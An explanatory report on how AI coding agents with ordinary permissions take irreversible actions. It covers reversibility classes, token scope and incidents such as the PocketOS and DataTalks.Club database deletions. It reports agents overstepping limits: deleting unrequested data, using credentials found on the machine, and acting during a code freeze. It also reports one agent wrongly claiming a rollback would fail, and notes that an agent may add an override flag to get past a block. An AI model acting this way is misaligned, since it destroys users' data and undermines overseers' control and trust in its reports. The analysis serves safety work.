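# Irreversible one-shot actions available to an AI agent with ordinary permissions

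## What makes an action irreversible

An irreversible one-shot action is one that an AI agent takes in a single step, or in a few steps close together, and cannot undo. Examples include deleting the only copy of a database and emailing a customer's records to the wrong address. An agent can do either with the sort of access that companies routinely give employees, developers and automation scripts, without a long plan or a break-in. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 case in which a coding agent erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backup on the same volume.

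### The basic terms

An agent is an AI model equipped with tools that let it act, such as running commands, calling web services or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, uses nearly the same definition. A run is one continuous period of work by one agent, from receiving a task to stopping. During a run, the agent acts through tool calls, each of which is a single request to a tool, such as one typed command or one request to a web service. A one-shot action takes one tool call, or a short series within a single run, and involves no plan that extends beyond that run.

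Permission means what a system will technically let the agent do, whether or not anyone meant it to. The agent usually gets permission by holding a credential, a password, key or token that proves to a system that it should accept a request. Every credential has a scope, the set of resources and operations it covers. *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives a sample access policy. The policy allows operations that include listing and restoring deleted storage volumes, and it covers all the volumes in one account. A program with only that policy can restore any deleted volume in the account but cannot delete one.

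Ordinary permissions are access of the routine kind, which the agent has without breaking into anything.

### May it, did anyone want it, can anyone undo it

When an agent does something alarming, people often confuse three separate questions: whether the agent was able to do it, whether anyone wanted it done, and whether anyone can undo it. Permission determines only whether the system will allow the action. An agent with access to a mailbox may well have permission to delete every message in it, though nobody would ask for that.

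Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its list, but along the way it archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages itself. They turn out to be low-priority threads and promotions, so Emily has lost nothing that matters. She had still asked only for suggestions. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure of authorization, meaning what the user actually delegated, and they count it whether or not harm follows. (They sometimes write "permission" where they mean authorization, as most people do in conversation, and the habit helps to blur the two questions.)

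Qu and colleagues tested coding agents by asking them to tidy a folder of five files, one of which held the only copy of a company's production credentials. In one run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five. As with Emily's emails, the agent had permission to delete the files, but nobody had asked it to. Unlike the emails, the credentials had no other copy, so the loss was irreversible. An action can also be irreversible when it is both permitted and wanted, as when a manager tells an agent to send a customer a price.

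Waghmare and Sufi (2026) distinguish reversibility from severity in *Can You Undo It?*, because an action that someone can later compensate for may still do a good deal of harm in the meantime. An irreversible action can also be harmless, such as sending a customer a thank-you note.

### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five reversibility classes. They assume each call succeeds as requested and judge its reversibility for a particular actor, given the rights and recovery tools that actor already has.

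| Class | What recovery takes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no outside state | Reading a file |
| R1, restorable | The actor puts the earlier state back exactly | Editing a private document that has a version history |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an equivalent state that the actor accepts, at a bounded cost | Booking a ticket that the seller will cancel for a fixed fee |
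| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; the class includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Revoking a colleague's access to a shared system |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation exists | Deleting the only copy of a photograph |

When a call has several effects, the worst one decides the class. A call that the scheme does not recognise counts as R4.

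Exact restoration, the test for R1, has three requirements. A version history or a copy made beforehand must contain the full earlier state. The actor must already have the right to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log, which records who changed what, can meet the first requirement even when the actor has no right to restore anything.

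An administrator can undo an R3 action even if the agent can't do so on its own, but nobody can undo an R4 action.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) traces the idea of irreversible actions to the saga pattern in database theory, which breaks a long transaction into steps and pairs each step with another that compensates for it. The paper sorts actions into four classes: idempotent (which in the paper means leaving the world unchanged), reversible, compensable and irreversible. An action *a* is reversible if there is a second action *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world exactly as it was.

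Zhai and colleagues also separate the agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world. Making the agent forget that it deleted a file does not bring the file back. They therefore argue that the effort needed to undo an action depends on the tools, and that a cleverer agent cannot reduce it once the action is done. Their scheme has no counterpart to R3, so it leaves out who is trying to undo the action, which matters a great deal in practice.

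### Four actions, step by step

**Editing a saved file.** An agent overwrites a paragraph in a private document that has a version history. The old text survives in full, an agent that could write the new text can normally write the old text back, and nobody outside has read the change. All three requirements hold, so the edit is R1. Without a saved copy, the same edit can be R4, and Waghmare and Sufi's test setup treated it that way when the copying step failed. If the document feeds a public web page, readers may already have relied on the wrong text. Even with a good copy, restoring the whole file can wipe out what a colleague wrote in the meantime.

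**Refunding a payment.** A refund through the payment processor Stripe takes one web request containing the merchant's secret key and the payment's identifier. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a merchant can cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only from the Dashboard, Stripe's web control panel. An agent with the key but no Dashboard login can therefore issue a refund but not cancel it. Once the window closes, the remedy in Stripe's *Canceling a refund* is to charge the customer again, for instance by sending a payment link, which the customer may ignore. For that agent, a card refund looks like R3. A merchant who had agreed in advance to absorb such losses might argue for R2, since refunds can never exceed the original charge.

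Whether a refund is reversible can depend on the payment method. For some methods, including bank transfers, Stripe has to email the customer for account details before it can pay. Until the customer replies, the agent can cancel the refund with the same key it used to issue it, so the refund is R2 on any reading.

**Deleting a storage volume.** A volume is a virtual disk rented from a cloud provider. On AWS, one short command deletes a volume that no machine is using. According to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume*, the data is then gone unless the customer prepared for the loss, for example by taking a snapshot, which is a copy of the volume at an earlier moment. The customer can rebuild the volume from the snapshot but loses everything written since, so the deletion is R2 if that loss is acceptable.

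The other preparation is the Recycle Bin, which AWS extended to volumes in November 2025. It is a form of soft delete, in which a deleted volume becomes unavailable at once but AWS erases it only after a set delay. This works only if someone created a retention rule beforehand. AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?* gives the delay for volumes as one to seven days. A volume restored in that time keeps its tags, permissions and encryption, according to AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025). By default, however, users don't have permission to restore volumes.

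The same command can fall into four classes. It is R1 if the agent also has permission to restore from the Recycle Bin, R2 if a recent snapshot is good enough, and R3 if only an administrator can open the Recycle Bin. It is R4 if there is no snapshot and no retention rule, or once the delay has run out.

**Emailing a customer.** Gmail gives users 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds to cancel a sent email, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. Outlook's recall function works only if the recipient has not opened the message and both sender and recipient have work or school accounts in the same organisation. A customer normally belongs to a different organisation, so the sender has at most 30 seconds to take the email back. Waghmare and Sufi put such an email in R4, and Anthropic also uses one as its example of an irreversible action. Zhai and colleagues instead class a sent email as compensable,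 because the sender can follow it with a correction.

### Why disclosure is always R4

The disagreement is about what a correction can repair. If an email gave the wrong time for a meeting, a second email fixes nearly everything by changing what the reader believes. But if the email contained another customer's medical history, a second one can't erase what the reader has learned.

Waghmare and Sufi put every intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because delivery breaks the requirement that no outsider has seen the change. A backup does not help, because it restores the sender's system but does not erase what the reader remembers. An operator who sets up and documents a reliable backup may lower the class of some other actions, but never that of a disclosure.

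This rule is blunt, since it puts the thank-you note in the same class as the leaked medical history, but there is a practical reason for it. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier uses only fixed records and the arguments of the call, with no AI model judging the content, so it can't easily distinguish a harmless email from a ruinous one. *POLAR* (2026), a system by Kang, Cho and colleagues, reaches a similar result by giving each action a reversibility score between 0 and 1. An action with an exact inverse scores *w*, a weight attached to the record of that inverse. An action with only a compensating action scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* is what the compensation fails to recover. An external side effect scores 0.

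The rule is less clear for actions that notify outsiders only incidentally. Stripe, for example, can email a customer automatically about a refund. Waghmare and Sufi classify such an action by whether the actor can reverse the main change, and ignore the notification. They concede that the line between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

### What a tool's name leaves open

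*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades actions largely by type, using twelve fixed classes that run from reading data to creating further agents. It classes writing internal case notes as reversible and moving funds as irreversible. A bank can then list the permitted and prohibited classes before an agent starts work. However, a payment someone could still cancel gets the same grade as a settled wire transfer. *POLAR* instead makes some scores depend on the current state of the system.

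Waghmare and Sufi take an intermediate approach, giving each tool a base class, adding rules for particular arguments, and letting an operator record local exceptions. Their test of closing a browser tab illustrates why a base class is not enough. They typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. A tool's name can also mislead. An AI assistant helping with the classification proposed R0 for a browser tool called "find" because it missed an option that makes the tool write its output to a file.

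Their registry applies the scheme to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The base class is R0 for 333 tools (about 62%) and R4 for 115 (21.5%). Of the rest, 31 are in R1, 18 in R2 and 39 in R3.

Most of the tools only read. Of the 203 that do more, 115 are R4. Few tools have effects that an agent could undo exactly.

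These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of them with AI assistance and rated 148, mostly by approving the AI's proposals in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were lower. Agreement was good at the two ends of the scale, where Sufi kept 28 of 34 R0 labels and 30 of 34 R4 labels. It was poor in the middle, where Sufi kept only one of 31 R1 labels and moved 20 of 33 R3 labels up to R4. The disagreements were about whether an outsider might have seen the change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for possible failures.

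The 51% match rate probably makes the registry look worse than it is, because the sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the rate to about 74%. Both figures are weak evidence of accuracy, since they rely on one reviewer, a coauthor who saw the AI's suggestions first. The direction of the changes is more informative. If Sufi's ratings are closer to the truth, the registry tends to overstate how much an agent can undo.

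The share of tools in R4 is also a poor guide to how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Its Claude model judged each call from its context, often without being able to tell a real action from a simulated one. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files many times in one task.

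## How ordinary permissions come to allow drastic actions

An agent may be able to delete a production database even though nobody decided to allow it. It may run under the login of the person who started it, and so have all of that person's authority. It may have a general tool, such as a command line or a web browser, that can do almost anything the machine can do. Or it may find a credential that someone created for another purpose. All three applied at PocketOS in April 2026.

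### Working under the user's login

A coding agent often runs on a developer's own machine. Unless someone confines it, it has the same access to files, networks and saved logins as any other program the developer starts. In an example from *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a developer asks a coding agent to fix failing tests in a program's login code. The job needs only a few files and a command to run the tests. But the harness, the software that turns the model's output into real commands, has all the developer's privileges, and the model chooses what to use them on.

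An agent that runs under a developer's account has the developer's full permissions for every command, whatever the task. Security researchers call this ambient authority. If the agent is fixing tests and tries to delete a file, the system checks only whether the developer may delete it, not whether the fix requires it.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) connects ambient authority in coding agents to the "confused deputy" problem, which Hardy described in 1988. Hardy's deputy is a program that acts for two parties, holds some authority from each, and has no way to keep the two authorities separate. A coding agent takes instructions from the person who installed it, but it also reads files, web pages and tool descriptions that other people wrote. If one of those contains an instruction to delete something, the agent may follow it and issue the command under the user's login.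 The system that receives the command has no way to check where the instruction came from. Attackers can exploit this, but the damage doesn't require an attacker. If the model guesses wrong about which disk to delete, its command carries the same authority.

Saved logins create the same problem in cloud services. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announces a command that connects agents to Railway, the cloud platform that PocketOS used, through the developer's existing command-line login. The developer therefore does not have to create a separate credential for the agent, a step at which they could have chosen narrower permissions.

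In December 2025, an incident involving an AWS engineer's use of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, briefly interrupted Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of AWS's 39 regions. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role, meaning the set of permissions attached to the login, was broader than expected. Amazon publicly blamed user error and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. However, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, sources told the Financial Times that AI tools had the same permissions as human workers but that their output did not go through the approval usual for human work.

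Amazon is right that a person with that role could have caused the same interruption, but that doesn't mean a person would have. A dangerously broad role may go unnoticed for years if the people who hold it never use most of its permissions. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

### A tool that can do almost anything

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, calls a tool narrow-purpose if it reaches one constrained environment. Stein's example is a tool that sends cryptocurrency, whose use and risk are both obvious. A general-purpose tool reaches an open-ended environment, for example by controlling a web browser, moving the mouse or running arbitrary code. The same browser tool can fetch a file the user needs or a piece of malware, and it can press any button on any site where the user is logged in.

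The shell, a program that runs typed commands, is the general tool that coding agents rely on most. An agent can use it to edit a file, erase a disk, start another program or send a request to a web service. An agent with permission to run commands can therefore do nearly everything that the account it runs under is allowed to do.

Users can try to narrow what an agent may do, but a rule that looks narrow can be very broad. Claude Code lets users write rules that allow certain commands to run without the user's approval. A developer who is tired of approving Python scripts might allow every command that starts with "python". But a Python script can delete folders, read passwords and call web services, so the rule allows nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* treats rules for Python and similar interpreters as essentially the same as allowing any command.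 As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule for shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every command outright and that another 43% had interpreter rules.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* describes two more ways that permissions allow more than intended. Some ordinary utilities can open a shell, so allowing the utility also allows the shell. Developers also often keep credentials in environment variables, settings that a program normally passes to every program it starts, so the credentials reach whatever the agent runs. If one session can read secrets, run commands and open network connections, it has everything it needs for a drastic action. The paper contrasts this with Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 security principle that a protection mechanism should need two keys to unlock it.

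### A credential made for something else

Scripts have to work when nobody is there to type a password, so developers save tokens in files. Any program that presents such a token can use it. The provider's system grants a request if the operation falls within the token's scope. It doesn't consider why someone created the token, and often only that person remembers.

An agent with access to a developer's files can read these tokens, and some models have used them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February, describes tests of the model as an agent. The American Bazaar reports that in one case the model used another user's access token for GitHub, a site that hosts code. In another, it found a token for the messaging service Slack in its environment and used it to reach systems it was not supposed to use. The system card also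 warned that the model could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without asking first, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*. The agent at PocketOS ran on the same model eleven weeks later.

### The PocketOS deletion, permission by permission

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which Railway hosted. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A little later, once Railway had recovered the data, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the provider's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

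The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of the system developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Crane does not describe the mismatch in detail. The agent tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. Both accounts agree that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a Railway token to delete a volume. It found one on the user's machine, in a file unrelated to the staging task. It could read the file because it had access to the machine's files in general, not just those the task required.

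Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses through which customers reach a service. According to Abdelwahab, however, the token covered the whole account, which is the most access a Railway token can have. Crane says he did not know it could delete production volumes and would never have stored it if he had.

The agent then ran one command, which sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the platform instructions. The request contained the token, the operation name volumeDelete, and the identifier of a volume that turned out to be the production one. Railway's system confirmed that the token was valid and deleted the volume, as it would have done for a deployment script. Crane says this took nine seconds. Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse the same action, but the API at that time deleted immediately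 without asking for confirmation.

Afterwards, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including an instruction never to run destructive commands on the code's version history unless the user asked. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. Still, the facts are consistent with a wrong guess about scope. The reply also shows that the model could read the rules, but written rules do not stop a command from running.

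The backups seemed to disappear along with the database. Crane concluded that they were gone after noticing a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy he could restore himself was three months old.

### Railway's four kinds of access

A Railway account can belong to several workspaces, typically one for each team. A workspace contains projects, and a project can contain separate environments, such as staging and production. Railway's *Public API* describes three types of token that follow this structure. A fourth kind of access uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user log in through a browser and approve particular permissions for an outside application.

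| Kind of access | What it covers | What Railway recommends it for | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user may do, in every workspace | Personal scripts and work on one's own machine | Yes |
| Workspace token | All resources in one workspace | Automation that a team shares | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Deployments and automation for one service | Only if someone had created it for production |
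| OAuth | What the user approved | Outside applications that act for a user | Only if the user's approval covered it |

The answers in the last column follow from the scopes, assuming a token can perform any operation within its area. Railway mentions no narrower limit for the three tokens. A user creating a token from the account settings gets the broadest kind by choosing "No workspace" from a menu, though the phrase could easily suggest less access.

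The request that Crane published partly supports Railway's description of the token. It carried the token in a header that account, workspace and OAuth tokens use. Project tokens use a different header, which rules out a project token but does not distinguish an account token from a workspace one.

### Where the two accounts differ

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that "every token is effectively root", root being the user with full control on many computer systems, and that customers could not restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that the right scope existed, but concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which one to pick and that the easiest path led to a token with more access than the work required.

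Each is partly right. Railway did offer tokens for a single environment, and one made for staging would have prevented the deletion. But Crane needed a token for managing domains, and none of Railway's three token types is limited to that kind of operation. If the domains belonged to the production environment, even a project token, the narrowest type, would have had to cover production, and so probably the production volume too.

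They also describe the loss differently, mainly because they wrote at different times. Crane wrote more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS had gone back to the three-month-old copy, and he had spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from Stripe records, calendars and emails. That morning, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Stripe was still billing some newer customers who were no longer in PocketOS's database.

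Abdelwahab says that Railway then recovered the database and that the customer has all its data. In his account, the API call removed the backups from view without destroying them. Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not customers set up their own. He does not say which copy Railway restored from.

Later accounts have tended to repeat Crane's version. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident database, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But Crane had given 30 hours as the time he had waited for an answer about recovery. His customers were already working again by then, though with large gaps in their records.

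Under Waghmare and Sufi's classification, the deletion was R3, because neither the agent nor PocketOS could recover the data without Railway's staff. Nobody at PocketOS could have known on the Saturday that the deletion was R3. For more than a day it looked like R4, and the company had to treat it as R4.

Crane blames Cursor for advertising protections that did not work and Railway for designing an API that required only a valid token to delete everything. Abdelwahab stresses that the API behaved as it always had, and that the agent bypassed the dashboard's safeguards by calling an old part of the API directly. This is true, but the API was a documented and legitimate means of access, and Railway has since changed it so that it, too, allows 48 hours for recovery.

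Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's own MCP server instead. It uses OAuth and short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which workspaces and projects to expose, and offers only a fixed list of tools. The fixed list prevents the agent from using other operations. But his conclusion that an agent cannot "go rogue" there goes too far, because the agent could still use any destructive operation on the list or choose the wrong target.

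### How common such permissions are

No one has counted how many agents hold a token like Crane's, but two large studies measure what kinds of tools people install for agents and what agents do with the tools they have.

Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, the programs that make tools available to agents. The data cover November 2024 to February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Stein used download counts to estimate how much people used each kind.

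Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. (The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, gives the starting share as 24% in one caption.) General-purpose tools grew more slowly, from 41% of downloads to 50%. 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved some ability to act, so the tools that are hardest to restrict can usually also change things.

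Only 36% of the published tools can act, which is close to the 38% of tools in Waghmare and Sufi's much smaller registry that do more than read. But these tools account for about 65% of downloads over the whole period.

These figures have serious limits as a measure of use. A download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent called any of its tools, yet Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Only 3,854 of the servers had download data. The data leave out private tools, cached copies and many remotely hosted servers, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The sorting into the three groups is fairly reliable, as human reviewers agreed with the model 81% of the time. The sorting into general and narrow tools is less reliable, with 72% agreement.

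Action tools are not necessarily dangerous either, and most support work that Stein rates as medium-stakes, such as administering computer systems. The census also covers only the tools, not the credentials they use. A database tool that is harmless with a token for an empty test project can be ruinous with a token for production.

Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls comes closer to showing how agents actually behave. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. The other 20%, about 200,000 calls, came from agents with no apparent safeguard. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000.

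It matters whether the 8,000 irreversible calls came mostly from closely supervised agents or from the others, but the overlap between these groups cannot be determined from the headline figures. One worrying sign is that a person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex.

Claude made these judgements too, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. In their checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the figures for human involvement as an upper bound. Claude may also miss a customer's safeguards or later human review, because these do not always show up in the call. The sample covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have spread quickly since then. By Anthropic's count, the share of GitHub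 projects with coding agents at work has more than doubled since the end of 2025.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before running commands or changing files, but *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who see many such requests stop reading them closely. In Anthropic's usage data, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. These numbers come from one product, used mostly for software, and some of the rise may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

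By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. Users rejected 3% of the prompts that did appear, compared with 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The low figure could mean that most requests were reasonable, or that people had stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation, and has since made an automatic reviewer the default on several of its subscription plans.

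Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Watching works well enough when an agent spends twenty minutes rewriting the wrong file. It would have helped little at PocketOS, where the deletion took one request and, until Railway changed its API, stopping the agent afterwards could not have reversed it.

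## Deleting data, backups and logs, and switching off monitoring

The agent at PocketOS deleted one volume, which it had specified by ID in its request. In many other well-known cases, the command applied to far more than the agent expected. A short command can affect a whole folder, or every resource on a list that nobody has read.

### Destroying everything on record

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community with more than 100,000 learners, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. On the night of February 26, 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. He managed both sites with Terraform, a tool that creates databases, servers and networks from a written description. Terraform keeps a "state file", a list of everything it manages, and its destroy command deletes everything on that list.

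In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev explains that he had recently changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing resources, so when Claude Code ran it, it started building duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one. It then said it would finish with the destroy command because this would be cleaner than deleting resources one by one.

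That would have been sensible with the original state file, but with the old one, the command deleted the course platform's database, network and servers, including two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The agent had full rights over production, and Grigorev let it run Terraform without reviewing each plan himself. Claude had advised him to keep the two sites' infrastructure separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

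Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also required the swap of state files, which Grigorev did not notice.

The automated snapshots disappeared along with the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan to get a faster response, which adds about 10% to his bill. AWS's support staff then found a snapshot that he could not see from his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

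### The wrong variable and the wrong folder

In July 2026, developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's latest model, had deleted files and entire production databases. One developer lost nearly all the files on a Mac. On Mac and Linux computers, the HOME variable stores the location of the user's home folder, which usually contains nearly all their personal files.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, looked into what he called a handful of reports. He said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that the model typically tried to point the HOME variable to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This could happen if, for example, the agent changed HOME in one shell but ran its clean-up command in another, where it still had its old value.

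Most of these deletions happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox or automatic reviewer, so the agent could delete anything the user could. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, guiding more users towards safer permission settings and adding further safeguards. Sottiaux's explanation fits the lost home folders well but does not obviously account for the deletion of a production database on another server.

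Anthropic's models made similar mistakes in August. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes one loss to a clash between variables. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, also from Tom's Hardware, describes another case, in which the model mistook the home folder for a temporary backup.

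Deleted files may be impossible to recover. Docker, a company that makes software for isolating programs, describes a deletion command that ended in "~/", the shorthand for the user's home folder. The developer lost family photos, years of projects and saved passwords, which also broke Claude Code's login. By the time anyone tried to recover the files, the solid-state drive had cleared the space they occupied.

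A command can also start in the right folder and then move outside it. In September 2026, a developer was using Claude Code on Windows to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a test copy of the project.

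*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the developer's analysis of what happened next. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 were live.

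The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something, but the script had already finished. The script had also damaged the project's history in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the saved contents were gone, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

The evidence for this case is weaker than for Grigorev's. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that it rests on a now-deleted Reddit post, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the number of files lost. But the mechanism is ordinary, and any deletion script that follows links without checking where they lead can cause the same kind of loss.

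### Production against instructions, and by mistake

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service for building and running software online, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent then apologised for a "catastrophic failure". The user, investor Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly told it not to make changes without his approval.

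The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. The agent later told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones, which removes the agent's permission to change live data.

On July 28, 2026, Claude Opus 5 erased the live database of a personal website without disobeying instructions. A developer had connected the model to the database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to that structure. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, it ran a command that compares two versions of the structure. To make the comparison, Prisma empties and rebuilds a disposable "shadow" database. The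 agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address.

Prisma emptied the database as designed, deleting all 22 tables along with users, reviews, almost 130 records about software tools and 21 comparison pages. It then began to rebuild the tables from outdated instructions that left out two of them. Backups preserved part of the content, and the developer rebuilt more from other sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that most of the content was eventually recovered.

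A command for comparing databases can delete one, though nothing about the command suggests this. Prisma describes another case in which a request about a single field ended with 87 deleted tables, because a settings file pointed to production and nothing checked it. Even a clear warning may not help. Prisma notes that when its tool blocks an automated command, the error message includes the option that overrides the block. A person may read that message as a reason to stop, but an agent trying to make the command succeed may add the option.

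### Which copies survived

On November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox and told the story as a public warning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Dropbox had kept earlier versions of the files. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, describes these versions as outside Claude's reach and concludes that backups must be kept where the agent cannot touch them.

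| Case | Permission the agent held | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Full control of production through Terraform | Course platform and 2.5 years of student work | Snapshot that only AWS could see |
| GPT-5.6 home folders | All of the user's file access | Home folders | None reported |
| 48,218 files | Write access to the test copy and the live project | Live project files and local history | None reported |
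| Replit | Write access to the live database | Records on executives and companies | The platform's rollback function |
| Claude Opus 5 | Direct access to the live database | All 22 tables | Backups in part, the rest from other sources or rebuilt |
| Law notes | Ability to delete the professor's files | Syllabus and a year of notes | Dropbox's version history |

The recoveries broadly fit Cross's conclusion. PocketOS also got its data back from copies that only its provider could reach. Futurism reports that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for everyday computer work, deleted the family photos of a man named Davidov. Apple's support staff told him he could restore an earlier backup from iCloud, Apple's online storage. In the 48,000-file case, the Git history was in the same folder as the files and was damaged with them.

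This is partly circular, because a copy that the command could reach would usually have been deleted too. A copy that survived was also not necessarily out of the agent's reach. Grigorev's snapshot clearly was, but Baude's old versions may not have been. Nobody has disclosed how Claude accessed his files, and an agent controlling a browser in which he was logged in to Dropbox might have been able to delete the old versions as well. Replit's rollback is harder still to classify, because the agent's belief that the rollback would fail does not show whether the agent could have interfered with it.

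The evidence therefore supports the more modest rule that a copy survives when the command that deletes the original does not also apply to the copy. Keeping the copy outside the agent's permissions is the most reliable way to ensure this, because it protects the copy even from commands that nobody foresaw.

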